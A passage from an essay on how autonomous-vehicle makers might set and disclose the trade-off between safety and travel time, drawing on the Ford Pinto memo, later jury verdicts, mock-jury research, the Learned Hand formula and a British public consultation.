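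Disagreement needn't prevent a decision, since towns set speed limits even though people disagree about them. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on judgements that citizens give in a popular vote. They add that such software would keep to those judgements, whereas human drivers abandon their principles when they are late. A vote on sideways position could already use their method. A vote on delay would first need an experiment in which caution delays the participants.

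### A number that a jury can read

Even with good data and broad agreement, a company might hesitate to write down its exchange rate. The example usually cited as a warning is the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision.

In 1973, Ford engineers compared the costs and benefits of a design change to reduce fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over. They estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit came to $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million cars and light trucks at $11 each would cost $137 million, so the estimated cost exceeded the benefit.

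Ford prepared the memo for federal regulators, and it covered rollovers in American vehicles in general, though it became famous as the calculation by which Ford let Pinto drivers burn in rear-end crashes. The $200,000 per death came from the regulators' own work, and the memo's conclusion depended on that low figure. With injuries priced in proportion, the change would have paid for itself at about $570,000 per death, or roughly $4 million in today's money, which is less than a third of the current official value.

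In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned in a Ford Pinto at 13. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million. The jury never saw the famous memo, but it did hear how little it would have cost Ford to make the Pinto safer. The appeal court upheld the reduced award and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

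General Motors faced a similar verdict in 1999. A Los Angeles jury saw a 1973 memo in which an engineer put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at $2.40 per car, and it awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet. A judge later reduced that award too.

These cases also involved severe injuries and cheap fixes, so we can't tell from them how much the calculations themselves angered jurors. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for estimating the value of a statistical life, tested the effect of such calculations in experiments published in 2000. Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a car company that had left a fire risk uncorrected. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the repair with the value of the lives it would save.

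The mock jurors tended to punish the company more for having done the analysis, and a higher value of life tended to produce larger awards. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors treat the company's figure as a starting point and go above it to send a message. A company that used today's official value might therefore fare worse than one that used a much lower figure, or none. A company's lawyers would have good reason to worry, although the size of the effect in a real trial is uncertain because mock jurors read a short description and don't hear lawyers or deliberate for days.

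The result is awkward because American negligence law can require much the same comparison. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. At the official prices, the formula gives the same threshold for the parked-cars street as before, 6 in a billion. An engineer who makes this calculation honestly is following a recognised legal test, even if the email about it disturbs a jury.

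There is still a strong case for disclosure. A company that refuses to write down an exchange rate still has one in its weights, thresholds and waiting times, which lawyers and investigators can obtain after a crash. Federal investigators found Uber's one-second wait without the company having to put a price on a life. A rule that nobody has justified may look worse in court than one with a reasoned explanation. Disclosure also lets outsiders object before anyone gets hurt, and Menon and Alexander argue that people can't give informed consent to a risk without such disclosure.

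Those benefits go mostly to the public, while the company that discloses first takes the legal risk alone, so good intentions probably won't be enough to make a company go first. A company would be in a better position if a regulator had published the exchange rate and required everyone to use it, since jurors could no longer blame the company for inventing it. Complying with a government standard doesn't always protect a manufacturer in American courts, but it is usually useful evidence.

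### Safe enough for what?

Publishing an exchange rate would address only some of people's concerns about self-driving cars. In 2018 and 2019, the British government commissioned discussions with 150 members of the public, in five places over three weekends. The participants wanted proof of safety, but their support also depended on who would benefit, who would be accountable and whether new regulators would oversee the companies. One woman asked how she could be sure of her safety when sharing a driverless ride late at night, a risk that collision rates don't measure.

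For these participants, "safe enough" depended on what the vehicle was for and whom it served. A 6-in-a-billion risk to a child might seem acceptable from a minibus taking patients to hospital but outrageous from an empty robotaxi hurrying to its next customer. Putting a price on passengers' time accounts for some of this difference, but not for the view that a hospital visit is a better reason to endanger a child than a shopping trip.

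Traffic law mostly ignores such reasons. Apart from emergency vehicles, everyone has the same speed limit, whether they are visiting a dying parent or going shopping. Treating robotaxis the same way would be simpler and harder to abuse. But residents who get nothing from the service could reasonably ask why its cars should pass their children at 30 km/h when they could drive at 19.
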